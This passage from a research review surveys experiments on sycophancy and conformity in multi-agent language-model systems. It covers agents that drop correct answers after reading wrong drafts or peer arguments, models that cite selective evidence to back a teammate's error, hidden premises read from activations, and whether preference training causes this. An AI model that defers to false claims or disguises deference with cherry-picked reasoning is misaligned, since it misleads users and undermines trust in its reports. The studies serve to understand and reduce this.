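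The supposed source of the draft also made little difference. On 64 HotpotQA questions that GPT-4o-mini could solve alone, a wrong draft overturned its correct answer 26.6% of the time when it came from "a teammate", 25.0% when it came from "an unverified tool" and 28.1% when it had no stated source. The rate was still 25.0% when the agent was told that the evidence took precedence. With a blank draft, the agent got only one question wrong. A wish to please a colleague is a poor explanation for this pattern, though 64 questions are too few to rule out a modest effect.

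Drafts changed the accuracy of agents that had the evidence by an average of −0.6 points across all questions (95% interval −4.1 to +3.3). Correct drafts helped these agents on questions they couldn't solve alone, and wrong drafts made them miss questions they could have solved. These effects were large but mostly offset each other, as in the debates among copies of GPT-4o.

Gong and colleagues also had another model rewrite the drafts to argue for the opposite conclusion. They tested the second agent on LBMusique, another set of multi-passage questions, giving it the same evidence each time. It scored 68% with no draft, 90% with a correct draft, and 51% when the correct drafts had been rewritten to argue for a wrong answer.

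Every ordinary draft contained both an answer and reasoning, so these rates can't show which one misled the agents. But they show that a bad argument can mislead even an agent that has the right evidence.

### Users who argue for a false answer

A user can also argue for a wrong answer. In an early study of this, *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user pushed a wrong answer for up to seven turns. In some conversations, the user offered only a remark, such as that the wrong answer "makes way more sense to me". In others, the user gave a false rationale that GPT-4o-mini had written from a prompt the researchers had tuned to make the rationales believable.

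Liu and colleagues conclude that rationales amplify sycophancy. Their own tables mostly point the other way. These are the accuracies after the seventh follow-up from a user who gives feedback in favour of the wrong answer:

| Model | MMLU-Pro: remarks | MMLU-Pro: rationales | TruthfulQA: remarks | TruthfulQA: rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 39.8% | 68.8% | 30.2% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.8% | 40.9% | 64.6% | 33.1% |
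| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 42.4% | 10.4% | 44.9% |

Accuracy was higher with rationales in five of the six pairs. The claim of amplification is based on how often the models changed their answers, but a change can be a correction. Rationales also didn't always produce more changes. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer 38% of the time after remarks and 34% after rationales.

The results also don't show that rationales protect a model. The two kinds of conversation don't seem to use the same questions, and Claude's 68.8% appears to come from only 16 questions. As printed, the prompt for writing MMLU-Pro rationales also contains an odd instruction to argue that the chosen answer is *not* correct and then give an explanation that supports it. Some of those rationales may therefore have undermined the answer they were meant to defend.

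*Analysis of Sycophancy Across Questioning Styles* (Alonso Cancela, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tests on a larger scale how models respond to different ways of presenting a false answer. It uses 676 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Three models answered each question first in a neutral form and then with a user endorsing the false answer in one of five ways. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers from 1 to 5. For example, Llama-3.3-70B answered that a cat can die "once", which scored 5. When the user claimed that leading experts overwhelmingly believed in nine lives, it answered "nine", which scored 1.

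The next table gives the average number of points each model lost. A negative number means the model did better than with the neutral question.

| How the user presents the false answer | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an argument | −0.26 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| As the consensus of experts | 0.06 | 1.06 | 0.54 |
| As the view of a senior professor | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
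| With disappointment and frustration | −0.47 | −0.05 | 0.26 |
| With accusations of error and bias | −0.41 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Arguments didn't significantly worsen any model's answers. A claimed consensus lowered Qwen3-32B's score by more than a full point, with declines on 49% of the questions. Nothing significantly worsened Llama-3.3-70B's answers, and arguments, frustration and accusations all significantly improved them.

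Alonso Cancela's explanation is that even a spurious argument prompts a model to reason, and that reasoning recovers the right answer. This is hard to reconcile with the format, because the models had to answer in under 100 characters, which left them almost no room to reason in writing.

She also suggests that naming a falsehood may give a model something definite to reject. Only the neutral question left out the false answer. The explanation seems plausible because many of the false answers are well-known myths, and a prompt that mentioned the myth without any pressure would test it. It could explain why Llama improved, but not why arguments did less harm than a claimed consensus, since both kinds of prompt include the false answer.

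### Why the results look opposed

For the "argument" in the thesis, the user appeals to an analogy with unnamed "well-established principles", claims that any other answer would be inconsistent with them, and asks the model to "reconsider and validate this reasoning". The user gives no argument about the question itself, so this text is much closer to the generic text that Hao and colleagues used than to their specific rationales.

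Both studies tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its results are consistent. Empty argument did not significantly harm it in the thesis and made it less likely to follow a peer in the scripted experiment. A specific wrong rationale, which the thesis's single-turn tests don't include, nearly doubled how often it adopted the wrong answer compared with a bare statement.

A model can also reasonably give some weight to a claimed expert consensus, because real agreement would be good evidence and the model can't check whether the experts agree. Frustration and accusations are purer forms of social pressure, and their effects ranged from clear harm in DeepSeek-V4-Flash to improvement in Llama-3.3-70B. So the thesis mostly shows that a false report about what experts believe can do more harm than a hollow appeal to principle.

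The questions also differ. Training data probably contains many rebuttals of popular myths, whereas Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o wavered. Yang and colleagues found that models gave in to users more often when a claim took more work to refute, which fits this difference.

A wrong user may be able to mislead a group of agents without giving an argument. Suppose the user only asserts that the coat costs £100. An agent that accepts the claim and then has to explain its answer will write a rationale about this coat and these percentages, and its peers will read it. Sharing reasoning could therefore turn a bare claim into the most persuasive kind of error. None of these experiments tests this whole sequence, so how often it happens is unknown.

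### When the agent reasons for itself

An agent that works through the question before answering can compare its own reasoning with a peer's argument. Feng and colleagues found in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* that such reasoning usually helps when the user is wrong, but that it can also disguise sycophancy.

Gong and colleagues found a less reliable benefit when they asked the second agent to think step by step. On HotpotQA, this cut the share of right answers lost to errors planted in the drafts from 45% to 9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 15% to 1% for Kimi K2.6. With natural errors, their detailed results show almost no change in three of four models and a rise from 15% to 32% in GPT-5.4. Their main text describes the same test differently, reporting modest reductions in two models and increases in the other two, none of them significant. A planted error may clash with the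 evidence in ways that careful reading exposes, while a natural one often rests on a misreading that the second agent is also prone to make.

The models didn't always write out their reasoning when asked to. Among the cases in which a natural error prevailed, GPT-4o-mini wrote no substantive reasoning in 76% and GPT-5.4 wrote none in 87%. The results for these two models are therefore better evidence about the effect of asking for reasoning than about the value of reasoning itself.

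DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 did write out their reasoning, and in nearly all of their 60 failures they cited relevant evidence before following the draft. One question asked which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, added that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and then chose Wang "for consistency".

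Another failure is harder to spot because the model supports its error with a genuine quotation. Without a draft, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered that Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa in 2010. After reading a draft that gave 2005, it quoted a passage about a league win in 2005 and left out the cup win in 2010. A peer reading this explanation would see no sign of deference to the draft. It is unclear from the text whether the model overlooked the later match or accepted the draft's answer first and then chose a quotation to support it. Measurements inside models may help to answer this.

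Even without a persuasive peer, an agent may vote for one answer and argue for another. A 2026 audit of confidence routing, which uses agents' confidence to direct a discussion, found that an agent's bare answer in a poll differed from the answer it later gave in discussion in about a fifth of cases. Neither answer was consistently better. Chance could explain some of these differences, since GPT-4o changed its answer about as often when Hao and colleagues simply asked it the same science question again. Still, a designer can't assume that an agent's explanation will defend its earlier vote. Having agents share reasoning instead of bare answers may change which answers their peers see, as well as how much the peers learn about each one.

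### What a reader has to do with an argument

To benefit from an argument, a reader must at least notice when the conclusion doesn't follow. Gong and colleagues tested this by changing only the final answer in correct drafts, and at most one sentence that stated it, while leaving all the reasoning for the right answer in place. They used questions that the second agent had already answered correctly from the evidence alone.

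| Second agent | LBMusique: right answers lost | HotpotQA: right answers lost | Database queries: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 of 48 | 9 of 81 | 1 of 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 of 51 | 10 of 80 | 0 of 38 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 of 49 | 2 of 83 | 0 of 42 |

On the multi-passage questions, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes adopted a conclusion that the text above it contradicted. A shared argument can therefore influence those agents partly through its conclusion alone. On database queries, wrong drafts had done great harm, but changing only the conclusion did almost none, so the faulty reasoning or the faulty query itself probably misled the agents.

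A good reader can also learn from a peer that is wrong. When Kimi K2.6 wrote the drafts for LBMusique, 87 of them ended in a wrong answer. These drafts raised the second agent's score by 19 points on the 69 questions it couldn't solve alone, but lowered it by 23 points on the 18 it could. In 86% of the cases that improved, Kimi's reasoning contained the right answer even though its conclusion was wrong. The second agent wouldn't have seen that right answer if Kimi had shared only its conclusion, so this is some of the best evidence for sharing reasoning.

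A reader has to redo the steps of an argument to tell the good ones from the bad. The false rationale about GARCH includes the fact that volatility in the model depends on the squares of past shocks. Squaring removes the sign, so a fall and a rise of the same size must have the same effect, and the rationale's claim about falls can't be right. A reader can find this error from the rationale alone, but only by working through what squaring does. Likewise, an agent that reads "up 20% and down 20% cancel out" has to ask what each percentage is a percentage of.

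How well a reader does this depends on its acceptance rate for sound arguments divided by its acceptance rate for unsound ones. If it accepts 90% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by only 1.125. If it instead accepts 30% of unsound arguments, the factor is 3. Being more stubborn about all arguments doesn't help, because a reader that accepts 45% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones still has a factor of 1.125.

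In the matched GPT-4o experiment, the corresponding ratio for adopting peers' answers was 1.36 when agents shared bare answers and 1.26 when they shared reasoning, a difference that may be due to chance. Sharing reasoning improves on sharing bare answers only if it raises this ratio.

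## Measurements inside models that give way to their peers

When an agent drops a correct answer after hearing from its peers, they may have persuaded it, or it may only be repeating what they say. If agents share only their answers, the next round looks the same either way. But in Mansuri and colleagues' model of withheld dissent, an agent that keeps a correct belief while hiding it does little lasting harm. A designer might also recover that belief by asking the agent privately, which won't work if the agent has adopted the mistake.

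Researchers call such a private question a probe. Other methods measure activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer updates a list of numbers, and the model produces the next word from the final list. Researchers can translate the list at a middle layer into words, or train a simple classifier to recognise an answer in it. In activation patching, they also change the numbers. They run the model once on the question alone and once with the peers' messages, copy the numbers at one layer from the first run into the second, and check whether this restores the right answer.

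### Private answers that are worse than the public ones

In *Believed but Not Said*, ten copies of one model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, while one or three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked every other agent for its answer. In private, 0.6% of agents ended up giving the false answer when no one pushed it, compared with 44.8% when one agent did and 60.5% when three did.

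The agents gave way in private more often than their public messages showed. When three participants pushed the false claim, the others gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of the turns after hearing it, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Agents whose private answer was right endorsed the claim in only 2.3% of their turns, so agents rarely agreed in public while disagreeing in private. Some of the gap comes from the open chat format, which lets an agent with a false private answer ignore the claim or hedge. Agents did so in 58% of such turns. If they had to reply "correct" or "incorrect", they would presumably endorse the claim in some of those turns.

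The wording of the probe also affected the result. It asked for an answer based on the agent's knowledge and the discussion, so an agent might have just reported what the group had said. When the researchers asked for the agent's own view instead, agents kept 86.4% of their false answers. The final share of false answers fell from 58.8% to 53.1% overall, but from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma-4. The recent discussion was still in the prompt, and it hadn't altered the model itself, so "changing its mind" here means giving a different answer when the prompt includes that discussion.

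Agents adopted the false answer more often when more of their peers already had. An agent that hadn't yet adopted it did so in 9% of rounds when none of the other ordinary agents had, and in 66% when at least five had. This doesn't show that the converted agents caused the rest to switch. All of them were copies of one model working on the same question, so if five had switched, that model was probably easy to sway on that question. The converted agents also endorsed the false answer in only about a third of their turns, which limited their chances to persuade others.

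Agents that publicly endorsed the false claim were also more likely to change their private answers. Among agents whose private answer was right before a round, 39.7% of those that endorsed the claim gave the false answer afterwards, compared with 2.3% of those that corrected it. Some may have switched before they spoke, but among agents that spoke first in the round, the figures were still 27.8% and 1.8%. An agent that was already wavering might be more likely both to endorse the claim and to switch, and the researchers say that only a controlled intervention could show whether endorsing causes the change. If it does, one-word verdicts could make a temporary concession last.

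### A premise that survives the change of answer

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked inside models for the opposite pattern, in which an agent states its peers' answer but still represents something of its own. Ni and Zou first tried to read the agent's own multiple-choice answer from its activations. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell agents which letter to report regardless of their own answer. The method ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases, so it couldn't detect a concealed answer.

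They then looked for a step towards the answer. Suppose the question asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. A model has to get from the church to Spain before it can answer Madrid, although nobody in the discussion mentions Spain. It first answers correctly by itself, then three scripted peers all say Rome, and it answers again. Ni and Zou call the agent a silent dissenter if its activations still point to Spain while it says Rome. (This example is easy to follow but unrepresentative, because only one of the four models ever gave in on questions about capitals. Most of the evidence comes from other facts, such as the country of someone's birthplace.)

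Their main tool, the Jacobian lens, translates activations at a middle layer into words the model is disposed to produce later. They count how often the original premise ranks among the top 100 words in a vocabulary of at least 128,000, then subtract the same count for an unrelated place. Zero means the premise appears in the top 100 no more often than the unrelated place does.

| Model | Gave in, own earlier answer visible | Gave in, own earlier answer hidden | Premise reading after giving in, visible | Premise reading after giving in, hidden |
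|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In three of the models, agents that gave in still represented their original premise to some extent, even with their earlier answer in view. This representation was usually weaker than before. Compared with readings on the same questions when peers agreed with the agent, the reading was 89% as high in Qwen3.5-4B, about half as high in Qwen3.6-27B, 28% as high in Gemma and 6% as high in Llama.

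A model can represent a premise without believing it. All four models still represented the premise when Ni and Zou hid the agent's earlier answer, so a model can work the premise out again from the question while it states something else. Doing this doesn't require the model to have held on to a private opinion. A low reading is also weak evidence about what an agent believes. When a coordinator dictated the answer, the reading was close to zero in three of the models, although an order to report an answer gives an agent no reason to doubt its own.

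Ni and Zou tested whether the original premise was still usable by adding its direction to the models' activations. This restored the original answer in up to 41% of trials with Qwen3.5-4B and 19% with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they added the direction for an unrelated premise. It had no effect on Gemma or Llama. They picked the best strength for the added direction after seeing the results, so the positive findings are tentative.

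If agents often concealed right answers, a majority vote based on the answers in their activations should be more accurate than one based on their stated answers. Ni and Zou tested this in free debates among three copies of each model. After one exchange, the stated vote was right 71% to 81% of the time, and the activation vote was 2 to 8 points less accurate in every model. In later rounds, the stated vote remained at least as accurate as the activation vote for three models. For the fourth, Qwen3.6-27B, the stated vote's accuracy fell to 30% and then rose to 44%, while the activation vote's stayed at 66% to 69%. Conformity can't explain that fall, because of the 648 agents that had been right in round 1, 414 switched to an answer none of their peers had given and two adopted a peer's answer.

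Hiding the agent's earlier answer raised Qwen3.5-4B's rate of giving in from 8% to 89%. In Kasprova and colleagues' trials with one-word verdicts, the agents never saw their earlier verdicts, so some of their yielding may have come from that omission. But Llama gave in less when it couldn't see its earlier answer. This difference could come from the model or the format, because only Llama received the peers' statements as a user's message in a chat, while the others read a plain transcript.

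### Reasons, consensus and where a message appears

Ni and Zou also varied what the scripted peers said, which allows a small comparison between bare answers and answers with a reason. Some peers stated only the wrong answer. Others stated a false premise that led to it, as in "the country is Italy, and its capital is Rome". A third group stated the right premise but still gave the wrong answer, as in "the country is Spain, and its capital is Rome".

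| Share of agents that gave in | Bare wrong answer | False premise, then answer | True premise, then wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 49% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 52% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 97% | 8% |

Llama followed nearly every wrong answer its peers gave without reasoning, but almost none when the peers showed a step it could recognise as false. Seeing the reasoning can therefore protect an agent when the mistake is in a step it can check. When the false step comes earlier and the rest follows from it, the agent is at least as likely to accept the answer with reasoning as without it. The messages also differ in length, and Ni and Zou treat this comparison as exploratory.

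In the panel experiments of *Not Just RLHF*, the main subject, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read 400 humanities questions that it could answer confidently by itself. The three scripted peers argued for the same wrong option, persuasively in one set of texts and with deliberately feeble reasoning in the other. The table shows how often the model's activations ended up closer to the wrong answer than to the right one:

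| How the three peers' arguments appear | Persuasive arguments | Feeble arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed perspectives in the user's message | 36% | 10% |
| The same, plus a line saying that all three agree | 81% | 46% |
| Named models, plus that line | 76% | 30% |
| Named models in turns marked as the subject's own output, plus that line | 98% | 93% |
| Named models in the output of a tool, plus that line | 98% | 99.75% |

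A user who aggressively asserted the wrong answer without any peers scored 44%, and a statement that three models agreed, with no arguments, scored 30%. In the user's message, good arguments and a claim of unanimity each made a large difference, while naming the peers added nothing. When the same text appeared as the model's own output or a tool's, even weak arguments worked almost every time. Together with Ni and Zou's finding about visible answers, this suggests that a model can weigh text it takes to be its own heavily, right or wrong.

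The researchers then used four peers and varied how many were wrong. With three wrong peers and one right one, the model yielded on 13% of questions when the peers' texts were in the user's message, and on 60% when they appeared as its own output. With all four wrong, the figures were 80% and 97.5%. Swaying the model on most questions therefore took four wrong peers in the first arrangement but only three in the second. A developer who puts peers' answers in the agent's own side of the conversation could make it much easier to sway, even if the answers' wording stays the same.

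One right peer among three in the user's message cut the rate from 76% to 5%. A right peer that stated its answer without an argument cut it to 13%, so most of the protection came from the answer itself. This favours sharing only answers, as long as at least one agent still gives the right one. These figures are for questions that the model already answered with confidence. Hao and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o rarely abandoned a right answer when one of four peers gave the same answer, but that one right peer seldom corrected an agent that had started out wrong.

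The percentages depend on how yielding was measured. They come from activations at layer 25 rather than from the model's answers, and the prompt ended with the start of a sentence that forced the model to name an option immediately. When the researchers removed that ending and refitted the measure, yielding to four wrong peers dropped from 80% to 68%. Fitting the measure to five times as many questions lowered the figure to 49%, but also made the model seem to yield on 38.5% of questions when every peer was right. The researchers attribute this to a poorer match with the test questions. Some of the "persuasive" texts also accidentally supported the right answer. Without the affected questions, the rate of yielding to named peers in the user's message rose from 76% to 85%.

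### Where the answer changes

Activation patching gives some idea of at which layers the peers' messages take effect. In the main condition of *Not Just RLHF*, with three named peers, the messages lowered the probability of the right answer by 76 points. Copying in activations from the plain question made no difference at layers 10 to 12, but restored 29 points at layer 14, 67 at layer 16, and nearly all 76 from layer 18 onwards. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern in the same layers.

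A patch near the last layer would restore the answer almost by construction, since the model computes its output from those numbers. The sharp rise between layers 14 and 18 is more informative. The effect also came through attention, which brings in information from earlier text, and not through the other main component of each layer, which works on each position separately. This is consistent with the peers' text changing the answer partway through the computation, before the model writes anything.

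The researchers argue that pressure suppresses the model's usual reasoning rather than switching on a special mechanism for agreeing. Resetting the activation patterns that pressure had weakened lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 16 points, compared with 2 points for the patterns it had strengthened. Resetting both kinds raised the probability of the right answer by only 3.5 points, and most of the remaining probability lost by the wrong answer went to the other wrong options. The test covered 50 questions, and it is better evidence of how to weaken a wrong answer than of how the model lost the right one.

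Llama is the only model that both *Not Just RLHF* and Ni and Zou examined closely. When it gave in while its earlier answer was visible, its original premise almost disappeared, which is consistent with suppressed reasoning. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, the premise was readable again, so this suppression doesn't always happen when the model gives in.

### Whether training on human approval is to blame

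A common explanation of sycophancy points to the stage of training in which people compare a model's responses. Developers use these comparisons to build a reward score and then train the model to produce responses with high scores. If people prefer responses that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put this into a formula. Ideally, training changes the probability of each response *y* to

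new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*βr*(*y*)),

where *r* is the reward and *β* sets how hard the training pushes. Agreement with a false claim becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(*βr*) is higher among agreeing responses than among correcting ones. Suppose a model agrees 30% of the time and agreeing responses get twice the weight of correcting ones. Agreement then rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46%. A model that never agreed beforehand would still never agree, so this process amplifies a tendency and doesn't create it.

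*Not Just RLHF* compared base models, which are trained only to predict text, with their finished versions in four model families. The base model yielded at least as often as the finished one in 10 of the 12 combinations of family and type of pressure, and both exceptions involved Mistral. When the peers' text appeared as the model's own output, Qwen's base version yielded on 92% of questions and its finished version on 38%. So a model doesn't need training on human approval to conform to peers, and the later stages of training sometimes reduce conformity.

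That comparison can exaggerate how much less influence peers have on a finished model. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out that a claim changes a model's answer only if its effect is larger than the model's initial preference for that answer. Suppose a claim makes the wrong option ten times as likely relative to the right one. A model that initially prefers the right option five to one will switch, while one that prefers it fifty to one won't, although the claim changed the odds by the same factor in both. Later training made models' initial preferences much stronger. *Not Just RLHF* required every model to give the right answer a probability above 80%, but the strength of preference can still vary widely above that threshold.

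Yao and colleagues also separate deferring to a claim that comes with the question from dropping an answer already given, two behaviours that a group discussion combines. Every base model they tested deferred to such claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every further-trained version gave in more often than its base. This was already true after supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn from example conversations, before any training on preferences. In a debate, a wrong user's claim produces the first kind of pressure in round 0, and disagreeing peers add something like the second from round 1. *Not Just RLHF* shows the peers' texts to a model that hasn't answered yet, so its results for base models mainly concern the first kind of pressure.

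Other work also finds much of the behaviour in place before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models on three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and measure. Later stages can still contribute, since one model's tendency to echo a user's opinions rose from 80% after fine-tuning to 94% in the final version.

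Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lines of models through 741 stages of training. They wrote the model's first verdict for it, usually on a moral question, and then had a user object. In most lines, models began giving in to the objection before the later training, which seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues. This may be because a model defends its own answer better than one written for it. Earlier and later training have also become less distinct. In OLMo-3 7B, yielding rose sharply during the earlier training, when developers added data that contained instructions, so a "base" model may already have learned from examples of an assistant doing as users ask.

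All these comparisons of training stages except *Not Just RLHF* involve a single user, and they mostly use open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They make it unlikely that preference training is the only cause of conformity, but they don't measure how much it adds in the largest current systems. Huang and Cai's most useful result for groups is that a checkpoint from Tülu-3 8B's own preference stage predicted which questions the final version would give way on far better than a model with the same base and different later training did. Copies of one finished model will therefore tend to give way on the same questions, so a wrong user who changes one copy's answer has probably changed the answers of most of the group.

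## Debates on benchmarks and applied tasks

Copies of one model tend to give in to a mistaken user on the same questions, so an obvious remedy is to have different models debate. Researchers have tested debates among different models and among copies on many standard benchmarks. In most of these trials, agents read each other's full responses, including the reasoning. No user states a view, so any mistakes come from the agents themselves.

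Such debates are poor evidence about whether a change in accuracy comes from sharing answers or from sharing reasoning. Between the first vote and the last, each agent sees its peers' answers, reads their reasons, works from a longer prompt and gets another attempt at the question. Any of these could cause a drop in accuracy.

### Strong and weak models in one group

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. The groups answered 100 questions from each of three tests, and the researchers repeated this five times. The tests were CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge, MMLU, and a set of school mathematics problems. Each group voted on its first answers, debated for two rounds and voted again. The table gives the majority's accuracy before and after debate for seven of the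 groups:

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8% | 81.4 → 82.2% | 94.0 → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0% | 82.6 → 81.0% | 93.6 → 94.6% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4% | 82.8 → 80.8% | 93.4 → 93.0% |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6% | 61.6 → 57.8% | 87.6 → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2% | 51.8 → 43.6% | 82.6 → 75.8% |
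| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4% | 33.6 → 24.4% | 43.6 → 46.4% |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4% | 57.8 → 63.4% | 86.8 → 90.2% |

Debate made the vote worse in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA and in seven on MMLU. On school mathematics, it improved the vote in six groups.

Wynn and colleagues stress that accuracy can fall even when stronger models are in the majority. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini were grouped with one weaker model, accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, but never by more than 2.2 points, which is within the noise. The effect is clearer for two Llamas with one Mistral, which lost about 7 or 8 points on every test. Three Llamas lost about 4, so roughly half of the loss seems to come from including the weaker model.

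Debate sometimes helped a group whose strongest member was outnumbered. A group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas gained 3 points on MMLU and 4.4 on mathematics, reaching 68.0% and 92.8%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% and 93.2%. The group with one of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU and still finished 19 points below its best member. When abilities differ this much, debate can improve a bad vote and still give the user less accurate answers than the strongest model alone.

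Some of that gain may come from settling ties. If three agents give three different answers, there is no majority, and the result depends on how the researchers break the tie. Debate at least produces a majority if it gets any two agents to agree. Before debate, the group with one of each model scored 57.8% on MMLU, eight points below a group with a second Mistral in place of the stronger Llama, which is hard to explain by the models' ability.

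Agents were most likely to drop a right answer when no peer shared it, as in the GPT-4o experiment by Hao and colleagues. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling agents that they would receive a fixed payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their total. The instruction didn't reliably reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases it increased them. Perhaps the agents were already trying to be right and took their peers' agreement as evidence. If so, a stronger incentive to be right would give them no reason to ignore that agreement.

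### Better agents and worse votes

Wynn and colleagues compare debate with the first vote, so their main results can't separate the influence of peers from the effect of answering again. *The Cost of Consensus* separates the two, using ten copies of one small model at a time. Each agent gave an answer with a short rationale and a confidence score, then revised it twice. In debate, it read the responses of all nine peers. In self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it read rationales that agents had written for unrelated questions, which lengthened the prompt without adding information about the question.

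The researchers used GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, their selection from five difficult MMLU subjects. The table compares the final answers of individual agents with those of the group:

| | Individual accuracy: debate | Individual accuracy: alone | Group vote: debate | Group vote: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 54.0% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
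| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 32.2% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 14.4% | 37.3% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9% | 62.2% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 42.4% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 59.0% | 63.5% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

The group vote was less accurate after debate in every row, although the differences for Llama aren't statistically significant. Yet in three rows, the individual agents were more accurate after debate than after working alone, so a study that measured only individual accuracy would have found that debate helped. Both happened for Llama on GSM-Hard, where voting added 8.8 points to the accuracy of agents that had worked alone, but only 2.4 to that of agents that had debated. As in the urn model, exchange made the agents' errors more alike, so voting helped less.

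Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens as self-correction, mostly because every agent read nine rationales in each round. Showing each agent two peers instead of nine cut token use by more than half for Qwen2.5-7B and left its accuracy on both tests about the same. It also reduced agreement on MMLU-Hard, where an average of 82% of agents gave the group's most common answer with two visible peers, compared with 90% with nine.

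#### How much of this is conformity?

The researchers mainly blame conformity, and report that agents adopted their peers' most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. That figure seems to include agents that already held the answer. When agents read rationales for unrelated multiple-choice questions, they were counted as adopting the most common letter about 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance with four options. Comparing debate with self-correction, in which agents have no contact, gives a better indication of peer influence. In the case with the 85.5% rate, 82% of agents gave the group's most common answer after self-correction and 90% after debate, so peers increased agreement by about eight percentage points.

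In the worst result, Ministral's vote on GSM-Hard scored 27.6 points lower after debate than after self-correction. Rationales for unrelated problems lowered the score by 17 points, so a cluttered prompt could account for more than half of the drop. On the same test, Qwen scored higher with unrelated rationales (63.2%) than with relevant ones (58.8%) or none. The unrelated rationales may have contained useful arithmetic or served as examples of how to set out the work.

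Sharing reasoning in a debate can also lower measured accuracy by making replies longer, without persuading any agent to change its answer. With a limit of 350 tokens on MMLU-Hard, 82% of Ministral's replies after debate ended before they reached a readable answer, compared with 30% after self-correction. Debate appeared to lower accuracy by 26 points, but the gap shrank to 3.3 points when the researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens.

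The advantage of self-correction also depends on how much randomness the researchers allow in the replies. With more randomness, self-correction lost its six-point advantage for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, and debate scored slightly higher, 61.7% to 60.0%. The significance tests on this benchmark also treat three runs of the same 100 questions as 300 separate cases, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Still, none of these small models gained reliably from debate over working alone.

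#### Three agents that come to vote as one

Batra and colleagues got a milder result with newer models. They had three copies of a model debate for three rounds and compared the outcome with the first vote and a no-peer control. Their questions cover knowledge, moral judgement and the refusal of harmful requests, so a "correct" answer sometimes means the expected behaviour. They excluded questions with unreadable answers. Most of those answers came from round 0, and including them would have made debate look better than it was.

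Debate beat the first vote by 1.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was 0.5 points and could be due to chance. Compared with the no-peer control, debate clearly helped only Llama, because Llama's accuracy fell when it reconsidered alone. In all three models, wrong unanimous answers were more common after debate than after the control. When debate turned a two-to-one split into unanimity, the agents settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

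To express how much independence the agents had left, Batra and colleagues calculate an effective number of voters:

*n* = 3/(1 + 2*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' being right. If their errors are independent, *ρ* is 0 and three agents count as three. If they are always right or wrong together, *ρ* is 1 and they count as one. On questions that had divided the agents in round 0, three agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, and as 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of answering alone. In terms of correlation, that is at least 0.9 after debate and less than 0.4 without it.

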